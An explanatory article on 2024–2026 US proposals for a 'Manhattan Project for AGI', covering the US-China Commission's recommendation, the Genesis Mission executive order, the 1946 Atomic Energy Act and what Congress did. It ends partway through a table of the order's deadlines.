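# Official Calls for a US Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024–2025

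## The official calls and the original Manhattan Project

Calls for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" are proposals that the United States government should drive the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at all mental work, as it once drove the making of the atomic bomb. The idea appeared in an official document on 19 November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, asked lawmakers to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve members approved the report. Of its 32 recommendations, they chose ten as the most important and listed this one first.

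A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He directed the Department of Energy to apply AI to scientific research and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The term AGI does not appear in the order.

Two questions arise about both documents. One is how they relate to the AGI scenarios that circulated in the same years, which were dated, detailed stories of how AI development could go. The other is whether the officials wanted to nationalize AI development or sponsor the private firms already doing it.

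### AGI, nationalization and state sponsorship

The Commission's definition of AGI sets two different standards. The first is that systems be as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. The second, much higher, is that they also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), an academic paper on when a state might attempt such a crash program, separates the two. It uses "AGI" for AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain, and "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. It also gives reasons to expect a short distance between them. A machine with human-level understanding would keep a computer's speed and memory, so it would start out superhuman in many areas, and it might then improve itself. The first standard is the core of the Commission's definition and the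 usual meaning of the term. Still, a program that aims to match people could reach its goal sooner than one that has to surpass every living expert.

Nationalization means the state takes ownership or binding command of AGI development, including what developers train and who may use the result. Under state sponsorship, the state funds, speeds up or coordinates work that private firms still own and direct. The amount of public money does not determine which term applies. A company could get almost all its revenue from government contracts and still be only sponsored, as long as it chose its own training runs. If officials could dictate those runs, that would be nationalization even if private investors owned every share.

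Levin and Maas thought that massive funding and strategic urgency would make an AGI effort resemble the original Manhattan Project. They thought such an effort could consist of secret support for private companies, with the work spread over many places, since computing does not need the concentrated infrastructure of a physics experiment. A "Manhattan Project-like" program could therefore fall under either heading, depending on its terms.

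Private companies were building the most capable American AI models in 2024, and they still are in December 2026. By then, public ownership had become a live political subject, and some writers used the word "nationalize" loosely. In July 2026, Mike Masnick applied it in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) to Trump's plan to talk with the heads of AI companies about the government taking a financial stake in them. Masnick also cited reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake. A stake of that size would give the state a share of the profits but would not, by itself, let it control what the company trains, so it falls well short of nationalization. Nationalization had not happened, but writers were arguing for and against it. In June, Adam Thierer warned against central management or ownership in R Street Institute's *The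 United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the end of October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still demanding a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

### What a recommendation, an order and a law can do

Much of the confusion about these calls comes from treating every official paper as a government decision. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributes the push to Congress, although the article correctly attributes the idea to a commission. Valverde (2024) went further in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, writing that Congress was considering the program. On the day of publication, Tong correctly reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the proposal came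 from a congressional commission, which stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission can only advise. Under its founding statute, which it reprints on its website, the four party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three members. The members must report to Congress every year and recommend action by Congress, the president or both. They may hold hearings, take testimony and request information from agencies, including the CIA, but they cannot give orders or start a program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), recommendations from congressional commissions are only advisory, and in most cases lawmakers have no duty to act on them or even reply. A unanimous vote is thus good evidence of the twelve commissioners' views, but it does not commit Congress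 to act.

An executive order is stronger, within limits. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order can have the force of law, but only if the president draws on a power from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress. A later president can generally revoke an order, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of one that rests on power Congress delegated. Trump could tell the secretary of energy to set up the Genesis Mission because the secretary works for the president, but he could not create money for it, and his order repeatedly made the work subject to available appropriations.

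A president's power to act against a private company by order alone is less clear. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills by executive order to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Richards notes that courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's analysis from that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Under that analysis, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. An attempt to seize an AI company without statutory authority would have to pass that test.

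Congress acts by statute, and the most important distinction is between authorizing a program and appropriating money for it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), an authorization defines what the government may do. It can establish an agency or program and set its rules, but it provides no funds. An appropriation provides budget authority, the legal permission for an agency to commit the government to spending. A program with an authorization but no appropriation has no money to spend. When the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund" an AGI program, it was asking for both. The Genesis Mission, which began by executive order, can draw only on money that Congress has already provided or later agrees to provide. Statutes can also bind private citizens directly. Within constitutional limits, Congress can forbid a company to own something, which a commission cannot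 do and a president ordinarily cannot.

The text of a recommendation or an order is evidence of what somebody asked for, while laws, budgets and contracts show what the government then did. Calculations of cost and computing power can show that a program of a given size is feasible, even if nobody has proposed it. Scenarios show what people imagine, which may matter a good deal if officials read them. Theoretical models of an AI race show only what follows from their assumptions.

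### The wartime program, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project had one defined product. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for the Congressional Research Service, treats this as a main reason why the project is a poor model for much else. The project was meant to produce an atomic bomb in response to the threat of a German one, and everyone involved could tell whether they had it. The government was also the only customer, so the product didn't have to sell on a market. Stine was writing about energy policy, where politicians had already borrowed the project's name. A House bill of January 2009 for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" had seven technical aims, from cheaper alternative vehicles to nuclear fusion. The House voted it down as an amendment that June by 256 to 172.

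AGI falls somewhere between the atomic bomb and energy independence. It is nominally a single goal, but it has no agreed test of success like the bomb's test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, and the companies pursuing it sell to the public. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think the wartime project was too narrowly focused to copy and prefer the Apollo program, which they see as an effort of the whole society. They may be right that Apollo drew more widely on the country. But choosing Apollo as the model does less to address AGI's lack of a clear goal, because Stine counts the moon landing as a goal just as clear and singular as the bomb.

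The Army ran the project, which took its name from the Manhattan Engineer District that the Army Corps of Engineers set up under General Leslie Groves. President Franklin Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval in January 1942, and final approval to build a bomb came that December. Groves later wrote that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about the project. The Commission, by contrast, published its request and waited for Congress to debate it.

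The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate, which covered only 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. Share of the economy is a more useful measure than total cost for comparisons across eighty years. Stine puts the project's peak year at 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal spending. Apollo also peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Levin and Maas used the same percentage as their benchmark, which came to roughly $80 billion a year for the US economy of 2020.

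Stine's date of 1946 for the peak year looks wrong. If 1% of federal spending equaled 0.4% of GDP, federal spending must have been around 40% of GDP, which fits 1944 or 1945 but not the first year of peace. The 0.4% figure is still a reasonable benchmark for the project's peak.

The government owned the Manhattan Project's main plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee for enriching uranium and at Hanford in Washington State for making plutonium, as well as the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Private firms and universities did much of the running, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. The chemical company DuPont operated Hanford, and the University of California operated Los Alamos. Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project, like Apollo, had been a matter of contracts with industry, and that an AGI project would likewise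 have to work through contracts with AI companies. He was right about the contracts but left out government ownership. DuPont did not own the reactors it ran or the plutonium they produced, whereas an AI company under an ordinary government contract would normally keep its data centers and models.

The U.S. Congress established a full state monopoly after the war, through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act moved the work from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission became the exclusive owner of all plants for producing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, except research facilities too small to yield enough for a weapon in a reasonable time. All fissionable material in the country became public property, no matter who had made it. Private persons could not make or acquire an atomic weapon without authorization,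 and they needed a license to build or use other devices that ran on atomic energy.

Congress also took control of atomic knowledge. It created a category of "restricted data" that covered the making of atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material. Sharing such data with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Congress revoked existing patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and barred new ones. It still left room for private work by requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to support outside research, and by allowing it to lend material for that research and keep hiring contractors to run the plants.

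The 1946 act combined government ownership, government command and control of information, which makes it about as complete a case of nationalization as American law offers. It was also comparatively easy to carry out, because the government had built nearly all of the atomic industry and Congress had little private business to displace. The act promised "just compensation" to the few who owned fissionable material or lost a patent. A similar law for AI would fall on large companies with investors and customers, and the compensation could be enormous.

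## The November 2024 recommendation to Congress

The Commission asked Congress for far less than the 1946 act contained. In about 130 words, it called for the program, defined AGI and listed two specific actions, one on contracts and one on priority in supply. It described these as "among" the actions it wanted, which left room for more, but it named no others.

### The wording

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The recommendation does not mention China, but China is clearly the implied rival, since the Commission exists to study it. The words "acquiring" and "capability" are more ambiguous. Government buyers use "acquiring" for building something in-house, paying a contractor to build it, or buying it ready-made. Military planners use "capability" for the power to do something, whoever owns the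 equipment. On the loosest reading, an agency with guaranteed access to a company's AGI would already have acquired the capability.

The clause on contracts states the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which is different from the government acquiring AGI. If an American company built AGI first and sold it only to private customers, the United States would lead, but its government would have acquired nothing. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who defended the idea, seems to have had government possession in mind. He told Axios in February 2025 that he would rather have the US government with this capability, and that he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government "any day of the week". But the contracts clause, which directs the money, sets leadership as the goal, so a company that wanted to keep its model could cite it.

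The two standards in the definition of AGI would cause trouble in a contract. A company could ask for its final payment once its system was as good as people in every cognitive domain, and the contracting officer could answer that it had not yet beaten the best mathematician, lawyer and novelist. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the report as defining AGI as systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, where the executive summary uses "surpass". That is presumably a slip. The Commission (USCC) kept both standards in *Two Loops*, a research paper on Chinese AI published in March 2026.

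The first of the two actions is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to go with it. Agencies normally buy with money that Congress provides one year at a time. Under a multiyear contract, an agency can commit to several years of purchases at once, and it usually owes the contractor a cancellation charge if the later funding does not arrive. A data center takes years to pay for itself, so a company's lenders would value a five-year commitment more than a one-year contract that might not be renewed. The money would go to "leading" AI, cloud and data center companies "and others", wording that favors the companies that were already ahead but excludes almost no one.

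Under the other action, Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under US defense-priorities rules. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a DX-rated order for chips or electrical transformers would go ahead of an order from a power company or from a weapons program with a lower rating. The commissioners did not say where the ecosystem ends. It surely includes chips for training AI, and it may include cooling equipment, gas turbines and construction steel. The limits matter because a top priority loses its value as more orders carry it. If every data center in the country had a DX rating, suppliers could not use the ratings to decide which one to serve first.

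Both actions are state sponsorship, unless the contracts take ownership or direction of the work away from the companies. The commissioners neither proposed nor ruled out such terms.

### What the commissioners left open

Anyone who set out to write the recommendation into a bill would have had to supply most of the program. It has no deadline, and it also lacks:

- a budget, whether as a sum, a range or a share of the economy;
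- a lead agency, since the secretary of defense would hand out the ratings but nobody in particular would run the program;
- a site, or any indication of whether the work should happen in one place or across the companies' existing data centers;
- a rule on who would own the trained models, which contracts could leave with the companies, license to the government or transfer to it outright;
- security rules, such as clearances for staff or protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, although a thief who copied them would take most of the lead that the program had paid for;
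- any safety condition, such as tests before use, proof that the developers could control the system, or grounds for stopping.

Some of the Commission's other recommendations were more specific. Three places further down the same list, it recommended a task force on export controls, the rules that limit what American companies may sell to China. The task force would report to the national security adviser, have its own budget and staff, and include people from five named departments. The Commission also gave the Commerce Department 30 days to inform Congress about certain export licenses. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) describes a government-owned, contractor-operated factory for military drones, with an operator chosen by competition and a preference for systems that could be in the field within 12 to 24 months.

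The commissioners asked for a state-owned plant elsewhere, but not for AGI. This is only modest evidence against reading nationalization into the 2024 text, because Kuiken gave Axios another explanation for the gaps. He said the commissioners had "sort of left" the details of the contracts to the executive branch.

Leaving the program's design to the executive branch is defensible, because the technology changes every few months and a commission with a small staff is poorly placed to design a procurement program. But Congress would have been voting without knowing what the program would do. One administration could have used the same authority to subsidize cloud computing, and another to set up a closed laboratory whose models only the government could use.

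### Where the idea came from

The Commission held six public hearings in 2024 and heard 59 expert witnesses. Commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg co-chaired a hearing on current and emerging technologies. The testimony they heard included *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its announced subjects were investment trends in Chinese AI, the institutions behind the technology's commercial development, Chinese rules for AI, and the effect of President Joe Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese technology. This is useful background for a commission on trade and security, but it is far from a plan for a crash program.

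The plan seems to have come from inside the Commission. Kuiken told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners, but did not say where he got it. One possible influence is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024 that forecast a government AGI project. OpenAI is a less likely influence. In the Reuters story on the recommendation, Tong noted that the company had called for more government funding of AI in a policy blueprint. But OpenAI released the blueprint only the week before the recommendation, and the Commission's report was current to 11 October.

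The unanimous vote is real support for the AGI recommendation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it covered the whole report, which made recommendations on subjects from online shopping to Taiwan. To register doubts about AGI by vote, a commissioner would have had to reject the entire report or break a bipartisan consensus.

Most of the public defense of the idea came from two members, Kuiken and Helberg. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the US military and could expect to gain from a large government AI program. His claims are therefore worth checking, though not necessarily false. When Reuters asked for an example of how a public-private partnership could speed up AI, Helberg suggested easier permits for data centers, saying that a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training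 of large models. Easier permits may well have been a good idea, but they are not in the recommendation and would not need a Manhattan Project.

Axios's interviewer pointed out to Kuiken that some people considered AGI dangerous because humans could lose control of it, and asked how the commissioners had taken that into account. Kuiken answered that he would rather the United States have AGI than China. This did not address whether anyone could control it, and American ownership would not make a system safer if its makers could not control it. Kuiken did accept that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said that people would have to confront them, but the recommendation does not require anyone to do so.

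Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, also joined the interview and was more relaxed about regulation. He said the new administration wanted to unleash American companies but was not "completely allergic" to rules as things developed. He was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead. Neither man said what would happen if the race and the rules conflicted, which is when a safety condition in the law would have mattered.

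### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Reuters on the day of publication that China was "racing towards AGI". If true, this would make the case for an American program much stronger, but the 2024 report contains almost no evidence for it. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times in nearly 800 pages, always in passages that recommend an American effort to build it. The introduction to the executive summary devotes two pages to what China's leaders did in 2024. Those pages never mention AGI, and they mention artificial intelligence only once, at the end of a list of industries that Beijing supports, after chips, aviation, batteries and robotics.

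USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that covers AI, opens by arguing that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will shift the balance of power in its favor and profit from them far into the century. The Commission added that Xi Jinping had recognized these advantages. Kuiken applied the same argument to AGI, saying it was critical that the United States be the first mover. Helberg did too, observing that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power.

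The commissioners' case for a crash program needed two further premises. The first was that whoever built AGI first would keep the advantage. The second was that China was trying hard enough, and was close enough behind, that American companies might lose without the government's help. The atomic bomb offers little support for the first premise, since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the Americans, with the help of stolen designs. The public had only Helberg's word for the second.

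As soon as the report came out, critics questioned whether China was racing to build AGI. They could cite Chinese documents, though old ones. The claim that China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030 usually rests on a plan that its State Council published in July 2017. The plan sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the country's AI industry in 2030, roughly $140 billion at the 2024 exchange rate, and calls for a fuller system of AI laws and ethical norms. These are the aims of a government that wants a big new industry, since a trillion yuan would be far too small a target if it expected machines to take over all mental work.

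A plan from 2017 is not conclusive evidence of what Chinese officials wanted in 2024, though. Most people who followed AI had completely changed their expectations by then, and governments do not publish everything they intend. The Commission also received classified briefings and had a classified annex for what it learned from them, so it may have had evidence that the public could not see. Kuiken's account makes this doubtful. He recalled telling the other commissioners not to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This advice would have made little sense if the commissioners had just read such an announcement.

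Critics also found technical errors, which are a weaker objection. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched on a model called GPT-3.5). It describes OpenAI, which is a company, as a closed model. It also says that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text", a phrase with no clear meaning. These errors have no bearing on whether AGI would change the balance of power, but they suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the draft closely. That may also be how a definition with two different standards ended up at the top of the list.

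Kuiken said that Americans should not wait for evidence, which was lacking, but should assume "that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is and act with some decisiveness. A sensible argument for this is that even a small chance of a hidden Chinese effort could justify paying for the US program, if coming second would be a disaster and the program would merely be expensive.

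But no evidence could count against such an assumption. Signs of a Chinese program would be a reason to race, and so would a lack of signs, because the agencies might have missed something. Announcing a race could also persuade China to start its own program, and a hurried program could produce the uncontrollable system that Axios's interviewer had asked about. The assumption ignores these risks and counts only the program's expense. Similarly, in the late 1950s, US officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the warnings helped justify a large buildup. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

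In January 2025, two months after the recommendation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful", as the administration was considering tighter export controls. R1 was good evidence for part of what Kuiken had said, that Chinese developers might be further along than Americans believed, without being evidence that the Chinese state had made AGI its goal. A country can have excellent AI companies even if its government mainly wants to improve manufacturing.

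The Commission's own later research tends to support that view. According to *Two Loops*, China uses the term "general AI" for systems with broad abilities across fields, while AGI refers to systems that rival human thought. China's emphasis is on goals such as higher manufacturing productivity and on models fitted to particular industries. The next month Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. People still disagree about what China's companies and officials were attempting, but the critics were right about what the Commission had published to support its most important recommendation.

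### The Commission's reports of 2025 and 2026

The commission published its next annual report on 18 November 2025, again with the votes of all twelve members, four of whom were new. Helberg and Wessel, who had led the 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, had left, but Kuiken remained. None of the six hearings in 2025 had AI in its title. Commissioners traveled to southern California to learn about quantum computing from companies and universities.

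USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as the most important. None of the public recommendations is for an AGI program, though several deal with AI in other ways. The commissioners wanted advanced chips to contain tracking technology to catch smugglers, and they wanted Chinese customers to rent access to powerful chips over the internet instead of buying them. They also proposed a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, which they described as the physical embodiment of AI.

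The Commission's most similar recommendation to the one from 2024 is about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. It asked Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, arguing much as it had in 2024 that being first could have irreversible strategic consequences. The commissioners wrote that "for the purposes of this recommendation" they presumed China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. This is Kuiken's argument about surprise, now stated in the recommendation itself. That is an improvement on 2024, because readers can see that the claim about China is an assumption.

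The quantum recommendation is also better drafted. It gives a date and three fields in which quantum computers should outperform ordinary ones: cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. It calls for laboratories, training and a new institute for quantum software. It doesn't specify an amount of funding, but a member of Congress could write a bill from it without first having to decide what the program was.

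One of the Commission's 2025 recommendations is secret, and the public list replaces it with a sentence referring readers to a classified annex on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, lists this item second among the ten key recommendations and describes it as being about the race in advanced technologies, including AI. The official sentence does not mention AI. The annex could contain a revised AGI program or something about chips, quantum computing, or biotechnology, but outsiders cannot tell. Neither the reference to the annex nor the rest of the public list shows whether the Commission still wanted a Manhattan Project.

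The Commission did not publicly repeat its AGI recommendation in 2025, and the omission still means something because the Commission does return to subjects it cares about. In its 2025 list, the commissioners recalled their 2017 and 2023 recommendations on screening foreign investment and added another. They also noted that Congress had adopted many of the 2017 proposals in a 2018 law. So a recommendation can become law within about a year, and the commissioners keep track of those that do. They did not claim any such success for the AGI program in 2025.

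By November 2026 Schriver was chair of the Commission, and Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program, had become vice chair. The report they presented on 18 November, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), focused more on AI than the previous one. It includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from wafer to weights" and another on how China turns data into assets and weapons. It has 30 recommendations, including, as before, ten key ones.

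Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, sets out the main AI proposals. The Commission wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits before Americans could use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for designated purposes such as critical infrastructure, national security work or handling sensitive personal data. Companies would also have to disclose more about where their models came from. Exporters of advanced AI chips would have to certify that a sale to China would not crowd out manufacturing and AI capacity that the United States needed, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging. The commissioners also proposed a national initiative to coordinate how federal agencies manage their data, and a rule requiring companies to get people's consent before selling their personal information.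 Even with consent, companies could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary.

None of the AI measures that Radio Free Asia reported is a program to build AGI. Like the DX rating of 2024, the proposed chip export rule is meant to secure scarce parts for American use. But the DX rating would have given one government-backed project priority, while the export rule would keep Chinese buyers out and leave American companies to compete for the parts.

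### What Congress did

In February 2025, Axios reported that lawmakers were busy with reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, and expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. Work on the AGI program apparently did not. No law has established or funded the program, and no bill to do so has come to light in the two years since the Commission recommended it. The November 2024 headlines that said Congress was pursuing a Manhattan Project were therefore also wrong about what happened next.

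Congress did put AGI into law in another form. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must work out how the Defense Department should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than anything now in use, up to and including AGI, and how to reduce the risks. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and assess rival countries' efforts to reach it.

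This differs from what the Commission wanted. The steering committee does not build or buy AGI, and it does not give AI companies' orders priority over others. The act is an authorization, so it provides no money. However, lawmakers told the committee to examine the technology's risks and the evidence about foreign rivals, neither of which the recommendation had addressed. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

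## The Genesis Mission and other executive uses of the comparison

Congress did not act on the AGI recommendation, but Donald Trump's allies, and later his officials, repeatedly invoked the Manhattan Project. They applied the comparison to weapons, data centers and laboratory science, but rarely to AGI.

### From the 2024 campaign to the Energy Department

The earliest of these texts, a draft executive order, had no official standing and predates the Commission's report by four months. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) reported that in July 2024, while Trump was still a candidate, some of his allies were drafting an order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. They also wanted an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and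 secure them against foreign adversaries. The article does not mention AGI, and the plural "Projects" suggests the drafters had several weapons in mind.

Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. Its spokeswoman told the Post that the document was not the institute's official position. The campaign answered with a 2023 blog post saying that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorized member of his team. The Post noted that more military spending on AI would probably benefit contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, whose executives had supported Trump. Jacob Helberg was advising Palantir when he promoted the Commission's proposal that November. This link between the two proposals is thin, but it suggests that the phrase was already popular among people close to defense-technology firms.

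Stargate was a private venture that Trump endorsed. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, he appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. They announced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI. The money was to come from the three companies, from MGX, an investment fund in Abu Dhabi, and from lenders. Trump hosted the event and promised emergency declarations to speed up construction and power supply. OpenAI's announcement said that the partners looked forward to developing AGI in particular. AGI was therefore a stated aim of the companies, but the government did not undertake to pay for the venture or direct it.

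Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had authority over federal land and laboratories, used the comparison repeatedly. On 3 April 2025, he called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" in the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The department had found 16 sites on its own land where data centers and new power plants could be built quickly. It was asking developers for ideas and aimed to start operations by the end of 2027. Later, in the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, Wright said that using the land for this purpose would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project".

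In both cases, the government was offering to lease out its property. Wright's stated goal, dominance, also differs from AGI. A country can dominate AI by having more data centers and better products than its rivals, even if no one ever builds a machine that matches people at everything.

On 19 November 2025 Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, told an energy conference in Knoxville, Tennessee, about a forthcoming "Genesis Mission". Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Plans 'Genesis Mission' to Boost US AI Development* (2025) that the administration meant the effort to signal that it considered the coming AI race as important as the Manhattan Project or the space race. "We see the Genesis Mission as equivalent," Coe said. Trump signed the order five days later.

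### What Trump ordered

In the text printed in the Federal Register, Trump begins with "a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI. A few lines later, he calls for a national effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which he credits with helping to win the war and laying a foundation for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. The comparison is partly about institutional history, since Trump was giving the new effort to the department and laboratories that grew out of the wartime project.

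The officials who promoted the order that day cited the Apollo program alongside the Manhattan Project or in place of it. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) names Apollo as the inspiration. Wright mentioned both in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News that the mission was the largest marshaling of the government's scientific apparatus since Apollo, as McKenzie reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). If the officials had chosen the Manhattan Project for particular features, such as secrecy or a single weapon as the product, they could not have swapped it so easily for the moon landing.

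The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the order. The closest it comes is a hope, in the section on purpose, for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which is broad enough to cover work on AGI. But that section only explains why Trump was acting. The next section establishes the mission and defines it as an effort to accelerate the application of AI to scientific discovery. That definition gives officials little support for building a general-purpose model to rival those of OpenAI or Google.

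The center of the mission is the American Science and Security Platform, which Wright must establish and operate. It has six parts:

- computing power, from the national laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services;
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work;
- computational tools, such as predictive models and simulations;
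- foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to federal, open and proprietary datasets, and to synthetic data that the department generates on its own computers;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct or assist.

The parts are supposed to work as a loop. Suppose a chemist wants a magnet that needs no rare metals. An AI agent would search decades of federal data for promising compounds, and a model trained on materials science would predict how each would behave. A supercomputer would simulate the best few, and a robotic laboratory would make and measure the ones that did best in simulation. Those measurements would go back into the data to improve the model for the next round of predictions. Much of this already exists in separate laboratories, but connecting it would be new.

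Trump made Wright responsible for carrying out the mission and gave Kratsios its "general leadership". Wright may appoint a senior official to run it from day to day, and he chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. Kratsios coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, and can issue guidance to them. They take part as far as their own laws and budgets allow, whereas General Groves had much more freedom to act when he ran the Manhattan Project in 1943.

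Wright also had to propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance, spanning six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios would then work with the other agencies to expand the list, and Wright would revise it every year.

The order leaves the terms for private partners open. Trump told Wright to work with outside organizations through cooperative research agreements, partnerships at the laboratories' facilities or "other appropriate arrangements". Wright was to draw up standard contracts, including ones for sharing data and models, and write policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. The order is firmer on security, requiring outsiders to pass vetting before they can use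 the platform and to comply with rules on classification, privacy and exports. Companies do not have to join, and those that do keep their own models unless they agree by contract to give them up.

The order commits no money. It makes six specific tasks subject to available appropriations, and a general clause at the end does the same for everything else. The only cost it assigns is that of printing the order, which the Energy Department must cover. The Institute for Law & AI noted at the time that the full vision would therefore depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners.

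### The leaked draft

Some press coverage gave the impression that Trump had cut controversial material from the Genesis order before signing it. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) compared the signed text with a draft that had leaked on 19 November, and correctly reported that the signed order lacked the draft's plan to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

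But the leaked paper was apparently a draft of a different order. FedScoop's *The Trump admin is readying an executive order on state AI law* describes six pages about overriding state AI laws, with a task force to challenge them in court and a role for two federal regulators. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* compares the leaked text with the order on a national policy framework for AI that Trump signed in December 2025, and the two are plainly versions of the same order. The confusion is understandable. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the technology industry was preparing for the order on state laws when Trump issued the Genesis order instead.

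The leaked draft is therefore not evidence that an earlier version of Genesis was about AGI. It mentioned the dangers people associate with very advanced AI only to dismiss them, describing a California law as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The White House removed that passage from the order on state laws before Trump signed it.

### The deadlines

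Trump set six deadlines, which count from the day he signed:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available from the government and from industry partners |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories and production facilities can run experiments or manufacturing under AI direction |
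| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
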